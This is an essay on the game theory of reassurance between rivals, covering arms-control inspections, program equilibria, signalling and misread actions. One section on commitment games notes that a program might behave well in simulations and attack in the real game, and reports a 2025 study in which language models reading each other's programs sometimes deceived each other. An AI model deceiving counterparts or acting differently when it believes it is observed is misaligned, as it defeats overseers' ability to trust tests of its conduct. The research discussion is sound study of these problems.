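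During the Cold War, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites couldn't keep track of medium-range missiles on mobile launchers. When the two sides began negotiating about these in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The resulting 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

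The Iraqi case is the most convincing because the recordings were private. In the others, officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons could have used the danger of spying as an excuse. Soviet leaders came to suspect their generals of this, and decided that the military was protecting its own incompetence more than any secrets. This happened under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was changing much else in Soviet foreign policy, so it is hard to tell how much the better inspection plan contributed. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

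A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a country was complying and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of the teams in Iraq shows why a country might not trust an inspector to do this, especially when its opponent is too strong for anyone to punish. Negotiators can also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme provided for close inspection of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw a loophole, while Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have found a stricter agreement too dangerous to sign. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) says that finding a way to prove compliance without inviting espionage is one of the technical problems any new agreement would have to solve.

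### Players that can read each other's programs

Inspectors look at weapons because they can't look at future decisions, but game theorists have studied players who can. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the underlying thought back to a 1956 article in which Schelling discussed committing oneself to a choice that depends on what the other side does.

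Tennenholtz's program holds back if the other program is an exact copy of it and attacks otherwise. If both players in the running game submit it, they stay at peace. A player that submits anything else will face an attack, so it can get at most 0. Peace is worth 1 to a benign player and 0.5 to a hostile one, so neither type wants to switch. Two hostile players, who would certainly fight in the ordinary game, can therefore stay at peace without either needing to know what the other wants.

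Peace is still only one of the equilibria. If one player submits a program that always attacks, the other can do no better than to attack too. The copying rule is also fragile, because two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would end up at war. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria based on this rule "very brittle". They prefer programs that run each other, because these respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written.

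Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability, say 5%, it holds back unconditionally. Otherwise, it works out what the other program would do against it and does the same.

When two such programs meet, A's program usually begins by simulating B's, which usually begins by simulating A's, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the program holds back without simulating the other, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. Each program further up the chain then copies the restraint of the one it simulated, until both programs hold back. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

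Suppose a hostile B submits a program that always attacks. A's program attacks too in 95% of cases, and B gets 0. In the other 5%, A does not attack, and B gets 1. B's average payoff is therefore 0.05, compared with the 0.5 it could have had from peace. The small risk of being exploited lowers A's average payoff against such an opponent from 0 to −0.025.

In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that look for a proof instead of running a simulation. Each program holds back if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs will both hold back, despite the apparent circularity, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement that both programs hold back. If there is a proof of X, both programs will find it and hold back, so X will be true. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true",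 one can also prove X. So X has a proof, and both programs hold back. A version of the theorem covers programs with limited time to search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) applies that version to players who would otherwise keep asking what each expects the other to expect, the regress that troubled Schelling.

### Showing a secret only to those who won't use it

These programs are designed for players who have nothing to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information, and its main example has the same difficulty as Coe and Vaynman's inspections. Two countries dispute territory, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks weakness is likely enough, it makes a low offer. A strong country 2 rejects the offer, and they go to war. A strong country 2 could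 avoid the war by inviting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

Suppose that country 1 gains 0.1 from a sneak attack that hits country 2's weak point and loses 0.2 from one that hits the other place. If it has to guess between the two at even odds, it loses 0.05 on average, so it won't attack. If inspectors show it the weak point, it can attack and gain 0.1. Country 2 therefore keeps inspectors out even when it is strong, and unravelling fails because refusing inspection no longer signals weakness.

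DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2's program reveals its secrets only to a program that will reveal its own and then carry out the agreed peaceful plan. If country 1's program would exploit the weak point, country 2's program detects this before revealing anything and switches to a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes outcomes with no wasteful war.

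The practical version extends Oesterheld's program and has the same small opening for exploitation. A program could also behave well in simulations and then attack in the real game, so DiGiovanni and Clifton conceal from each program how many levels deep in the simulation it is. This keeps it from distinguishing a simulation from the real game.

All of this depends on each player being sure that the program it reads will make the other's decision, and that the other can't replace it afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard demonstrating this as one of the main obstacles. Handing over a program may also reveal its secrets before the other side has agreed to anything. To avoid this, they suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can examine each other and report only what both have agreed to disclose.

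Each player must also understand what it reads. An AI system's commitments may be hard to find in the parameters of a neural network, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could interpret each other unless their developers had planned for it. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for their scheme. In experiments since then, language models have read each other's programs before playing. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the models both cooperated with and deceived each other.

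Schelling raised a more basic problem when he argued that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. What a government does in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies its staff have finished and how forcefully particular advisers argue. So a government could open all its files to a rival and still be unable to show whether it would attack in a crisis.

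## Can reassurance invite attack?

If Schelling's burglar believed that the householder would never shoot, he would have no reason to shoot first. But the same belief would encourage a burglar who robs only people he expects to give in. A government often can't tell whether its rival is frightened or looking for an easy victim. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Tsar Nicholas I, who broke off relations with the Ottoman Sultan shortly before the Crimean War. If he wanted control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, he may have wanted it out of greed or out of fear for Russia's security.

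The table shows what three kinds of player gain by attacking instead of holding back. The benign and hostile players have the payoffs of the running example. The greedy player, like the benign one, gets 1 from peace and 0 from mutual attack, but it gets 1.2 from attacking an opponent who holds back and 0.4 from holding back when attacked.

| Player | Gain from attacking if the other holds back | Gain from attacking if the other attacks |
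|---|---|---|
| Benign | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hostile | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greedy | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will attack, and an assurance from B lowers this to 20%. If A is hostile, it attacks with or without the assurance. If A is benign, its expected gain from attacking falls from 0.1 to −0.3, so it no longer attacks. If A is greedy, its expected gain from attacking rises from −0.16 to 0.08, so the assurance causes it to attack.

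Two greedy players are playing chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants to stand firm if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. Game theorists call actions *strategic complements* when one player's readiness to attack makes the other more ready to attack, as in the stag hunt, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes the other less ready, as in chicken. *Modeling threats and promises* (2023), a game-theoretic study of the Munich crisis, argues that Hitler called off his invasion of Czechoslovakia at the last minute in 1938 because he came to believe that the British, French and Czechs would resist.

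### When fear or greed takes over

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) work out which pattern to expect. In their model, two equally strong players each hold half of a territory, and each can challenge the other by sending troops into the other's half. If only one does, the other must concede or fight. If both do, they fight on equal terms. Both players dislike losing land more than they like gaining the same amount.

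Actions are substitutes when moving first gives no advantage in the fight, or when fighting does enough harm that a player who expects a challenge would rather concede than issue its own and end up at war. They are complements only when fighting does little harm and the side that moves first is much more likely to win. A large first-mover advantage raises both the loss from being caught unprepared and the gain from catching the other side unprepared, but the fear of losing land outweighs the hope of gaining it.

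For example, suppose a share x of the territory is worth √x, so half is worth about 0.71 and the whole is worth 1. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by more than about 0.21, actions are substitutes no matter how large the first-mover advantage is. If fighting reduces each payoff by 0.1, actions become complements once the side that moves first would win more than about 79% of the time.

Nikita Khrushchev seems to have seen the Cold War as a series of games of chicken. During the Berlin crisis he told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union. "No", Khrushchev replied, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

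The model implies that fear should never be the main problem between nuclear powers, since a nuclear war would do far more harm than losing the disputed territory. That conclusion assumes that a side facing a challenge can avoid the fight by conceding. It could do so if Soviet troops had occupied a city, but not if missiles were already on their way to destroy its own cities. Schelling's fear of surprise attack was about the second situation.

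The kind of game also determines which outsiders can do harm or good. An extremist who can set off a spiral of fear in some games cannot do so in chicken, where a pacifist can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

One form of toughness helps in both kinds of game. If B reduces the harm it would suffer in a fight, it will concede less when challenged, so A has less to gain from challenging it. Unless B would have conceded everything anyway, the change gives B no extra reason to challenge A. A government unsure of its rival's motives can therefore make itself harder to coerce without becoming more likely to start a fight.

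### Deterrence by doubt

Inspection raises the same problem, because evidence that a state is unarmed may calm a frightened rival but tempt a greedy one. Baliga and Sjöström show this with a model in which a large state, A, decides whether to attack a small state, B, that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. B first chooses how much to invest in a weapons programme, and A sees the amount. A larger investment is more likely to succeed, but only B learns whether it did. B can then admit inspectors to prove it is unarmed, display the weapons to prove it is armed, or reveal nothing.

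If everyone knows that A is fearful and would attack only to remove a threat, unravelling works as before, and only an armed B refuses inspectors. If everyone knows that A is greedy and wants B's natural resources, unravelling works in reverse. An armed B displays its weapons, so A can infer that B is unarmed if it reveals nothing.

Unravelling fails when B doesn't know whether A is fearful or greedy. Suppose a fearful A would gain 0.4 by attacking an armed B and lose 0.6 by attacking an unarmed one. It attacks only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to be armed. Suppose a greedy A would gain 0.3 by attacking an unarmed B and lose 0.7 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it thinks B is less than 30% likely to be armed.

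B's best policy is then to invest just enough to have a 30% chance of success and reveal nothing. The greedy A sees too much risk of meeting weapons, and the fearful A sees too little danger to justify a war, so neither attacks. B has no reason to break its silence once it learns the result, because revealing weapons would provoke a fearful A and revealing failure would tempt a greedy one.

If a new satellite, or a world government with the power to impose inspections, automatically reveals whether B is armed, A will attack an armed B if A is fearful and an unarmed B if A is greedy. If B thinks A is equally likely to be fearful or greedy, B faces a 50% chance of war however much it invests in weapons. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is greedy, it faces an 80% chance of attack when unarmed and a 20% chance when armed, so it has a strong reason to invest more. Forced disclosure causes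 wars that uncertainty about B's weapons would have prevented, and it can also encourage the spread of weapons.

This result requires a gap between the two thresholds. If the fearful A would attack once the chance of weapons passed 20%, any investment large enough to deter the greedy A would also provoke the fearful A. B must also be able to afford the programme and must not want the weapons very much for their own sake.

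The original version of the model, in Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), assumes that A can't see B's investment and that B's ruler may be "crazy" enough to share weapons with terrorists. If weapons are cheap enough and A always learns the truth, B is certain to try to acquire them. Leaving A unsure can make B less likely to try, which also benefits A. The problem is that A can't commit to leaving B alone once inspectors have found it unarmed. By going without inspections, A gives B some of the safety that a believable promise would.

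Doubt doesn't eliminate attacks in this version. Some opportunists attack an armed B that they would have left alone had they known about its weapons, while others leave an unarmed B alone that they would have attacked had they known it was unarmed. These mistakes can make B worse off even when A gains. If weapons are so expensive that B would not try to acquire them even under full inspection, A gains nothing by allowing doubt. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, likewise find that deterrence by doubt is best for everyone only under limited conditions, and that under others it leads to arming and conflict.

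Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear weapons fits the theory well. Declaring an arsenal could invite sanctions or an arms race, and admitting that it had none would remove whatever deterrence the doubt provides. A North Korean vice minister gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for his government's silence, saying that confirming it had weapons might cause the United States to act against it.

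Saddam Hussein is a less certain example. He thought that removing all doubt about his lack of weapons would embolden his enemies, so he rejected a suggestion to do it. But Coe and Vaynman think he obstructed inspectors mainly for his personal safety, and the doubt did not protect him from invasion in 2003.

### Appearing peaceful and appearing tough

Even a benign government has disputes in which it wants to get its way. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that reassuring a rival and bargaining with it call for opposite signals. A state tries to reassure a rival by showing that their goals are compatible. But to win a larger share of a disputed asset, it tries to show that it cares enough to fight, and it has reason to exaggerate both how much it wants and how badly it wants it.

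A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival can protect itself in a way that hurts the state, such as by arming or striking first. If the rival can't, the state does better by looking tougher than it is. The state's aims must also be fairly modest. A very greedy state would rather pursue its aims immediately, even if this provokes resistance, than wait and look friendly.

Governments sometimes signal firmness and reassurance at the same time on different issues. The United States has tried to show firmness towards China over Taiwan while the two countries remain unsure of each other's wider aims. On a single issue, a state may try to convince its rival that it will fight for one demand but wants nothing more. Yoder calls this signalling "intermediate compatibility". This is hard to convey, because evidence that the state is serious about its demand may also suggest that it will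 make another.

Yoder argues that proving peaceful intent is usually harder than proving resolve. A leader who will fight can safely stake his reputation on a public threat, since he doesn't expect to back down. He can also buy weapons that will be useful if war comes. A benign leader who cuts his forces becomes more vulnerable, perhaps to a third country as well. If he publicly promises restraint instead, voters may not punish him for breaking the promise. In experiments that Yoder cites, the public punished leaders less for broken assurances than for broken threats, or not at all.

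The rival may also not know which issue motivates a state's behaviour. China could want control of the South China Sea for natural resources or national identity, which would matter little to the United States. It could also want regional military power or command of trade routes, which would matter a great deal. A hostile government has good reason to claim a harmless motive, as Nazi Germany did when it told the Allies that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

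In open bargaining, however, a state gains by admitting which issues it cares less about. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

These arguments concern how often suitable signals are available, and Yoder allows exceptions to all of them. They don't show that a state must choose between looking peaceful and looking tough. A frightened rival needs to know that the state won't attack first, and a greedy one needs to know that it will resist. A state can do both, but it is hard to make the rival believe both.

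### Threats that need a promise

Schelling observed that a threat is useful only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Suppose a state will be punished with probability r if it rejects a demand and with probability s if it complies. If the harm from punishment is 1, the state should comply only if the harm from conceding is less than r − s.

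If a state would lose 0.3 by conceding, and its risk of punishment is 0.8 if it refuses (r) and 0.6 if it complies (s), it will refuse, because complying reduces the risk by only 0.2. Making the threat more certain might not help. If r rose to 0.95 but s rose to 0.85, complying would reduce the risk by only 0.1. Lowering s to 0.2 would make the original threat effective.

Kydd and McManus (2017) argue in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are widely useful to negotiators because each side usually prefers a range of settlements to war, and a threat can secure a better one within that range. Assurances are necessary only if war would break out without them, either because the sides place too little value on the compromises available or because power is shifting. In Yoder's account of this work, the threatened state must wonder how far the other's ambitions extend, and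 the state making the demand must prefer to limit its ambitions rather than fight. The model assumes that leaders suffer politically for breaking assurances, which makes the assurances credible. This assumption is doubtful if voters care little about promises to an adversary.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A stronger state is more likely to carry out a threat, but it is also better able to make another demand later. In the terms above, power raises both r and s. A record of keeping past agreements lowers s without lowering r, so strong states need such a record most.

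They tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and promised peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Each respondent also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

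On a five-point scale, a record of restraint made China's assurance about a third of a point more credible and had no detectable effect on the credibility of its threat. Military superiority made the threat 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist the demand if China had kept its agreement with Vietnam. They were also less willing to resist a stronger China, so in this case the gain in the threat's credibility outweighed the loss in the credibility of the assurance.

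The pattern fits the theory, but the record of restraint explained less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, deciding whether to resist a demand rather than whether to strike first.

Governments seem to neglect assurances. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) reports that American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how they are counted, and that published American security strategies contain thirteen times as many threats as assurances. The success rates alone don't show that a lack of assurances caused the failures, since states that are easy to intimidate may give in before anyone threatens them.

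Pauly finds more direct evidence in negotiations over the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Their governments feared punishment even if they complied, because they faced several demands or several hostile powers at once, or because a concession would reveal past misconduct and invite new threats. Pauly recommends that the threatening state attach separate penalties to separate demands, show that it can control allies who might punish the target anyway, and tell the target which misconduct is already known, so that confessing reveals nothing new.

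A threatened state that expects punishment whatever it does may decide to fight at once. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American forces crossed into North Korea. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, this convinced Mao Zedong that war with the United States was inevitable. He dismissed later American promises of restraint, and China entered the war.

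## What happens when a peaceful act is misread?

In most of the models so far, each side sees correctly what the other has done and is unsure only of its motive. Real governments sometimes misread the act itself. A radar operator may mistake seagulls for bombers, and a general may mistake an exercise for a mobilisation. A side that keeps its promise of peace can therefore appear to have broken it.

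### Alarms that answer each other

Schelling's model of such mistakes replaces his nervous householder with two rational governments, each with a warning system that can fail in two ways. The system may miss a real attack, or it may report an attack that isn't happening, and the government then launches what it believes is retaliation. With a fixed budget, a government can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. The more it fears an attack, the more false alarms it will accept. But each false alarm endangers the other side, which then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

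Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the victim, and both get 0 if the victim's alarm works. An alarm on its relaxed setting detects half of all attacks and never gives a false report. A lone attack is then worth 0.5 on average to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, as in the running game. An alarm on its sensitive setting detects 90% of attacks, but has a 10% chance of giving a false report that makes its owner attack. The table shows A's expected payoff from each setting if A doesn't attack unprovoked.

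| What A faces | A's alarm relaxed | A's alarm sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| B's alarm is relaxed, and B has a 10% chance of attacking unprovoked | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| B's alarm is relaxed, and B has a 15% chance of attacking unprovoked | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| B's alarm is sensitive, and B has a 10% chance of attacking unprovoked | 0.715 | 0.720 |

If each side has a 10% chance of attacking unprovoked, both can keep to the relaxed setting, and the chance of peace is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Then a rumour leads A to raise its estimate of B's risk to 15%, and A switches to the sensitive setting. False alarms now raise the chance that A will attack to 19%. This puts B in the position shown in the bottom row, so B switches too. Even if the rumour proves false, A keeps the sensitive setting, because false alarms have raised B's chance of attacking to 19% as well. The chance of peace has fallen to 66%, though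 neither side's goals have changed.

The margins in the table are thin because another effect works against the spiral. An alert opponent is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake is worse for the attacker, which is a reason to want fewer false alarms. In the example, A prefers the sensitive setting against a relaxed B once the risk of attack passes 11%, but against an alert B only once it passes 18%. Schelling noted that this effect could even outweigh the fear, so one side's more sensitive alarm would lead the other to relax.

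Both sides would gain by returning to the relaxed setting together, but inspectors can't check that kind of agreement. Better equipment may not solve the problem either, because some improvements in warning systems would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

### What an assurance can do for an alarm

Schelling compared the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each tempted to shoot on sight. Even if each is certain that the other watchman is a friend, he can't tell whether the man in front of him is that friend or a burglar, and a promise of friendship won't help him tell them apart.

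An assurance can still affect how much evidence its recipient wants before he shoots. Suppose both alarms are on the sensitive setting and B gives A an assurance that lowers A's estimate of an unprovoked attack from 10% to 8%. A's total risk of being attacked, including attacks triggered by B's false alarms, falls from 19% to 17%, which is low enough for A to choose the relaxed setting. B then has less to fear from A and relaxes too. In this case, a small change in A's beliefs about B's goals greatly reduces the chance of an accidental attack.

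If the alarm's sensitive setting is the only one available, two sides that have been assured of each other's peaceful goals, and trust them completely, would still have a 19% chance of war. Neither would gain by switching off its alarm alone, since it would then have no protection against the other's mistakes.

A false alarm leads to war only if somebody decides to act on it, as Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground, but it also makes them hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so neither side has to respond at once to an ambiguous signal.

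He also proposed that after an accident, one government could tell the other what had happened, ask it to take no action, and assure it that nobody was treating the accident as an attack. This kind of reassurance makes no claim about goals. Without it, the other government would have to guess what had happened and how its rival was interpreting it.

Returning to normal afterwards may be harder. If both sides have put their forces on high alert, whichever relaxes first is exposed to a surprise attack. Yet staying on alert makes further false alarms more likely. Schelling thought governments should work out a timetable beforehand for relaxing together.

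### A peaceful move that looks hostile

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study how a deliberate peaceful move can be misread, rather than alarms that go off when the other side has done nothing. Player A moves first, and player B chooses after seeing A's move. An attack always looks like an attack, but a peaceful move looks hostile with probability π. Hostile players always attack.

Take the running game with π at 0.1. If A's move looks peaceful, B knows that A is benign, and a benign B holds back. Suppose that a benign B attacks if A's move looks hostile. Then A gets 0 by attacking, because B will see the attack and answer it. If A holds back, it gets 1 when B is benign and reads the move correctly, and −0.5 otherwise. On average that is 0.85 − 1.35q, where q is A's mistrust of B. So A opens peacefully if q is at most about 0.63. In general, the cutoff is

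q ≤ 1 − l / [(1 + l)(1 − π)].

When the players moved at the same time, the cutoff was 0.5. Taking turns makes peace easier here because A can't catch B unprepared, so A no longer has a first-strike gain, g, to consider. It also removes the equilibrium in which two benign players attack only because each expects the other to. If A's mistrust is below the cutoff for taking turns, A can show restraint and count on B to see it nine times out of ten. This advantage over simultaneous moves lasts only while misreadings are fairly rare, and in the running game it disappears once π reaches one third.

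B's problem begins when A's move looks hostile. Either A is hostile, or A is benign and B has misread it. By Bayes' rule, B's mistrust rises from q to

q / [q + (1 − q)π].

If B's starting mistrust was 0.2, it now believes there is a 0.71 chance that A is hostile, so it attacks. Two benign players therefore have a 10% chance of conflict, which B will regard as self-defence. If B's starting mistrust was 0.05, it rises only to 0.34 and B holds back. B attacks only if its starting mistrust was above about 0.09. An assurance that brings B below that level is valuable because B will then not attack over an ambiguous act, even though A would have opened peacefully anyway and B would usually have seen it.

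Rarer misreadings don't always make this pair safer. Suppose B's mistrust starts at 0.05 and the chance of a misreading, π, falls from 0.1 to 0.01. B now relies more on what it sees, so a hostile-looking move raises its mistrust to 0.84 and it attacks. The chance of conflict between benign players rises from zero to 1%. It would be highest, at about 5%, with π just below the level at which B no longer attacks after a hostile-looking move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit James Fearon with drawing attention to this effect, in which moderately good information is worse than very good or very poor information.

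Little is known about how large π, the chance of a misreading, is between real governments. Acemoglu and Wolitzky guess that misreadings are more common between groups with little shared history or culture, and in covert or cyber operations, which are hard to observe. They cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans saw as consistent with existing policy and China saw as a significant escalation. Such cases are hard to count because the two sides disagree about whether the act was peaceful.

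Misreading also weakens deterrence. Suppose everybody knows that A is hostile and B is benign, and that A, unlike the hostile players above, can choose to hold back. If B always sees A's move correctly, A holds back, because peace is worth 0.5 to it and an attack that B answers is worth 0. With π at 0.1, A no longer always holds back. If A never attacked, B would treat every hostile-looking move as an error and not respond, so A could attack safely. In equilibrium, A attacks about 9% of the time and B answers about 56% of hostile-looking moves, some of which are peaceful. With π at 0.2, these figures rise to 17% and 63%.

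### Who knows about the mistake?

In Kydd's two-round game, players could learn from each other's first moves, which they always saw correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated games have many rounds, and any peaceful opening may look hostile. The players take turns moving first, remember what they have seen of each other's openings, and care only about the current round. Suppose both are benign, each starts with a mistrust of 0.3, and π is still 0.1.

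Suppose A opens peacefully and B misreads the move. If both know what B saw, the damage is temporary. B's mistrust jumps to 0.81, so it attacks, then attacks again when its turn comes to open. But A understands that even a benign B would do this, so A's trust doesn't fall. On its next turn A opens peacefully again, with a 90% chance that B will read the move correctly. One correct reading proves that A is benign, because an attack never looks peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that benign players in this position are certain to settle into peace eventually.

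If only B knows what it saw, conflict can become permanent. B attacks on its next turn to open, as before, but A doesn't know why. B may be hostile, B may have misread A's earlier move, or A may have misread B's latest move. Allowing for all three, A's mistrust rises from 0.3 to 0.69, which is above the cutoff of 0.63, so A attacks on its next turn. B expected this whether or not A was hostile, so it learns nothing and goes on attacking. From then on both attack in every round, and neither does anything that could correct the other's mistake. With these numbers, there is a 10% chance that this happens after the first move.

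If both had started with slightly less mistrust, at 0.2, A's mistrust would have risen only to 0.57, and A would have tried a peaceful opening again. But if such errors were half as common, A would have had less reason to blame a misreading for a hostile-looking move, and would have stopped trying peaceful openings even after starting at 0.2.

The historian Richard English, who has written about the Irish Republican Army, says each side in a long conflict starts the story at a different point: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence." Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio. Nationalist programmes meant for Serbian listeners made these villagers more likely to vote for extreme Croatian nationalists. This is good evidence that signals can increase hostility in people they were not meant for, but weaker evidence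 for the trap itself, because the programmes really were nationalist and the villagers may have understood them correctly.

### Short memories and recurring wars

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) offers an explanation of how conflicts end. In its model, each player represents one generation of a group and knows only how the other side most recently appeared to act. Players can see that they are in a conflict, but not how it began.

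Early on, a conflict is strong evidence that the other group is hostile, because there have been few opportunities for a misreading. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone has misread an act, so the conflict becomes weaker evidence of hostility. Eventually a benign generation decides that the conflict may have been a mistake and makes a peaceful move. If the other group is benign and reads the move correctly, peace returns until the next misreading.

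With a starting mistrust of 0.3 and π at 0.1, this fresh start comes every third round, and two benign groups spend about 19% of rounds in conflict. Making misreadings ten times rarer only lowers that share to about 12%. Conflicts start less often, but groups treat each one as stronger evidence of hostility, so they wait 25 rounds between fresh starts instead of three. As misreadings become rarer still, the share approaches about 11%. If starting mistrust also fell to 0.1, the share would drop to about 3%.

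This contradicts Kydd's conclusion, drawn from a game with a single encounter, that tragic conflicts between states that want only security should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In the model with short memories, better information makes such conflicts rarer but also longer. How far this applies to governments depends on how much they forget. Foreign ministries keep archives, but these record only what their own government saw.

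Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four decades of relative calm, they went to war again in the 1940s, partly because Conservatives feared that the growing Liberal party would shut them out of power permanently. When the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, mobs rioted in Bogotá, and the Conservatives took this for a Liberal move against them. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the way to a power-sharing agreement that ended the war in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this as a sign that the parties' beliefs had changed, not their preferences. But sharing power also removed the danger of permanent exclusion, so changed incentives may explain the peace as much as renewed trust does.

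The cycles in the model are regular because it assumes that everyone knows the date and can count the opportunities for error. If people don't know how long the two groups have been dealing with each other, the cycles become irregular. A leader may also be able to end a conflict early by choosing an act that is hard to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela. At the 1995 Rugby World Cup, he wore the South African team's jersey, which until then had been a symbol of the apartheid regime, and presented the trophy to the team's Afrikaner captain.

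### Private and public reassurance

The generations in these models can't explain themselves to each other. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025, revised 2026), by the economists Andrei Gyarmathy and Georgy Lukyanov, lets one side send a private message before both choose. The message is costly to the sender whatever happens next. As in the model with short memories, the sender remembers only how the other group seemed to act last time.

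Without messages, a meeting between two benign players always ends in conflict if the sender has an alarming memory. If, in the running game, this memory leaves the sender with a mistrust of 0.4 and sending a message lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, then in the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, a benign listener who receives the message holds back two thirds of the time. If 60% of alarmed senders send it, the chance of conflict falls from 100% to 60%. They also find that private messages don't shorten a conflict that has already begun. It ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. If that happens 10% of the time, the conflict takes ten rounds to end on average.

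These results should be treated with caution. In the proposed equilibrium, a benign sender with a reassuring memory never sends the message, even though it has more to gain from sending it than an alarmed sender does, because it is more confident of meeting a benign listener. The finding about length relies on senders who attack even after sending their message. A sincere message that can prevent a conflict should also be able to end one.

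The argument about leaks has a firmer basis, because it depends mainly on the stag hunt having two equilibria. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the message and what followed become public. If a leak shows that both sides held back, later generations can treat this as a reason to expect peace, and peace then lasts. If it shows that the attempt failed, they can treat it as a reason to expect conflict. Everyone then attacks, even benign players who would have accepted a new offer, because everyone else has seen the same record. If the failed attempt had stayed private, later generations would have had no such record.

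Both outcomes are possible with the same payoffs and the same chance of a leak, so the effect of publicity depends on how the audience interprets the record. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where institutions can turn a single success into a general expectation of peace. Otherwise they prefer private channels, which can prevent some conflicts without creating a record of failure. They cite Katagiri and Min, who studied documents from the Berlin crisis and found that private statements were often more credible to political elites than public ones.

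This is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that benign players recover from a misreading when both know about it, because in their game only the two players need to know, not voters or later governments. Two governments could use a private channel to tell each other how they had read a particular act, without making a failed attempt at peace public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognise each other's misreadings may be one of the most important things international organisations do. It could turn a permanent conflict into a brief one even if misreadings remained just as common.

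A hostile government can also falsely claim to have misread a peaceful act. If B attacks and then says that A's exercise looked like an invasion, A would need to see the evidence that B saw. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, on warning systems that would let each side see what appeared on the other's radar screen. A would then know that B had seen something alarming, but not whether B would have attacked anyway.

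## What if power or intentions change after the assurance?

Even when each side knows exactly what the other wants today, they may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger, because its present goals may not determine how it will use its new power.

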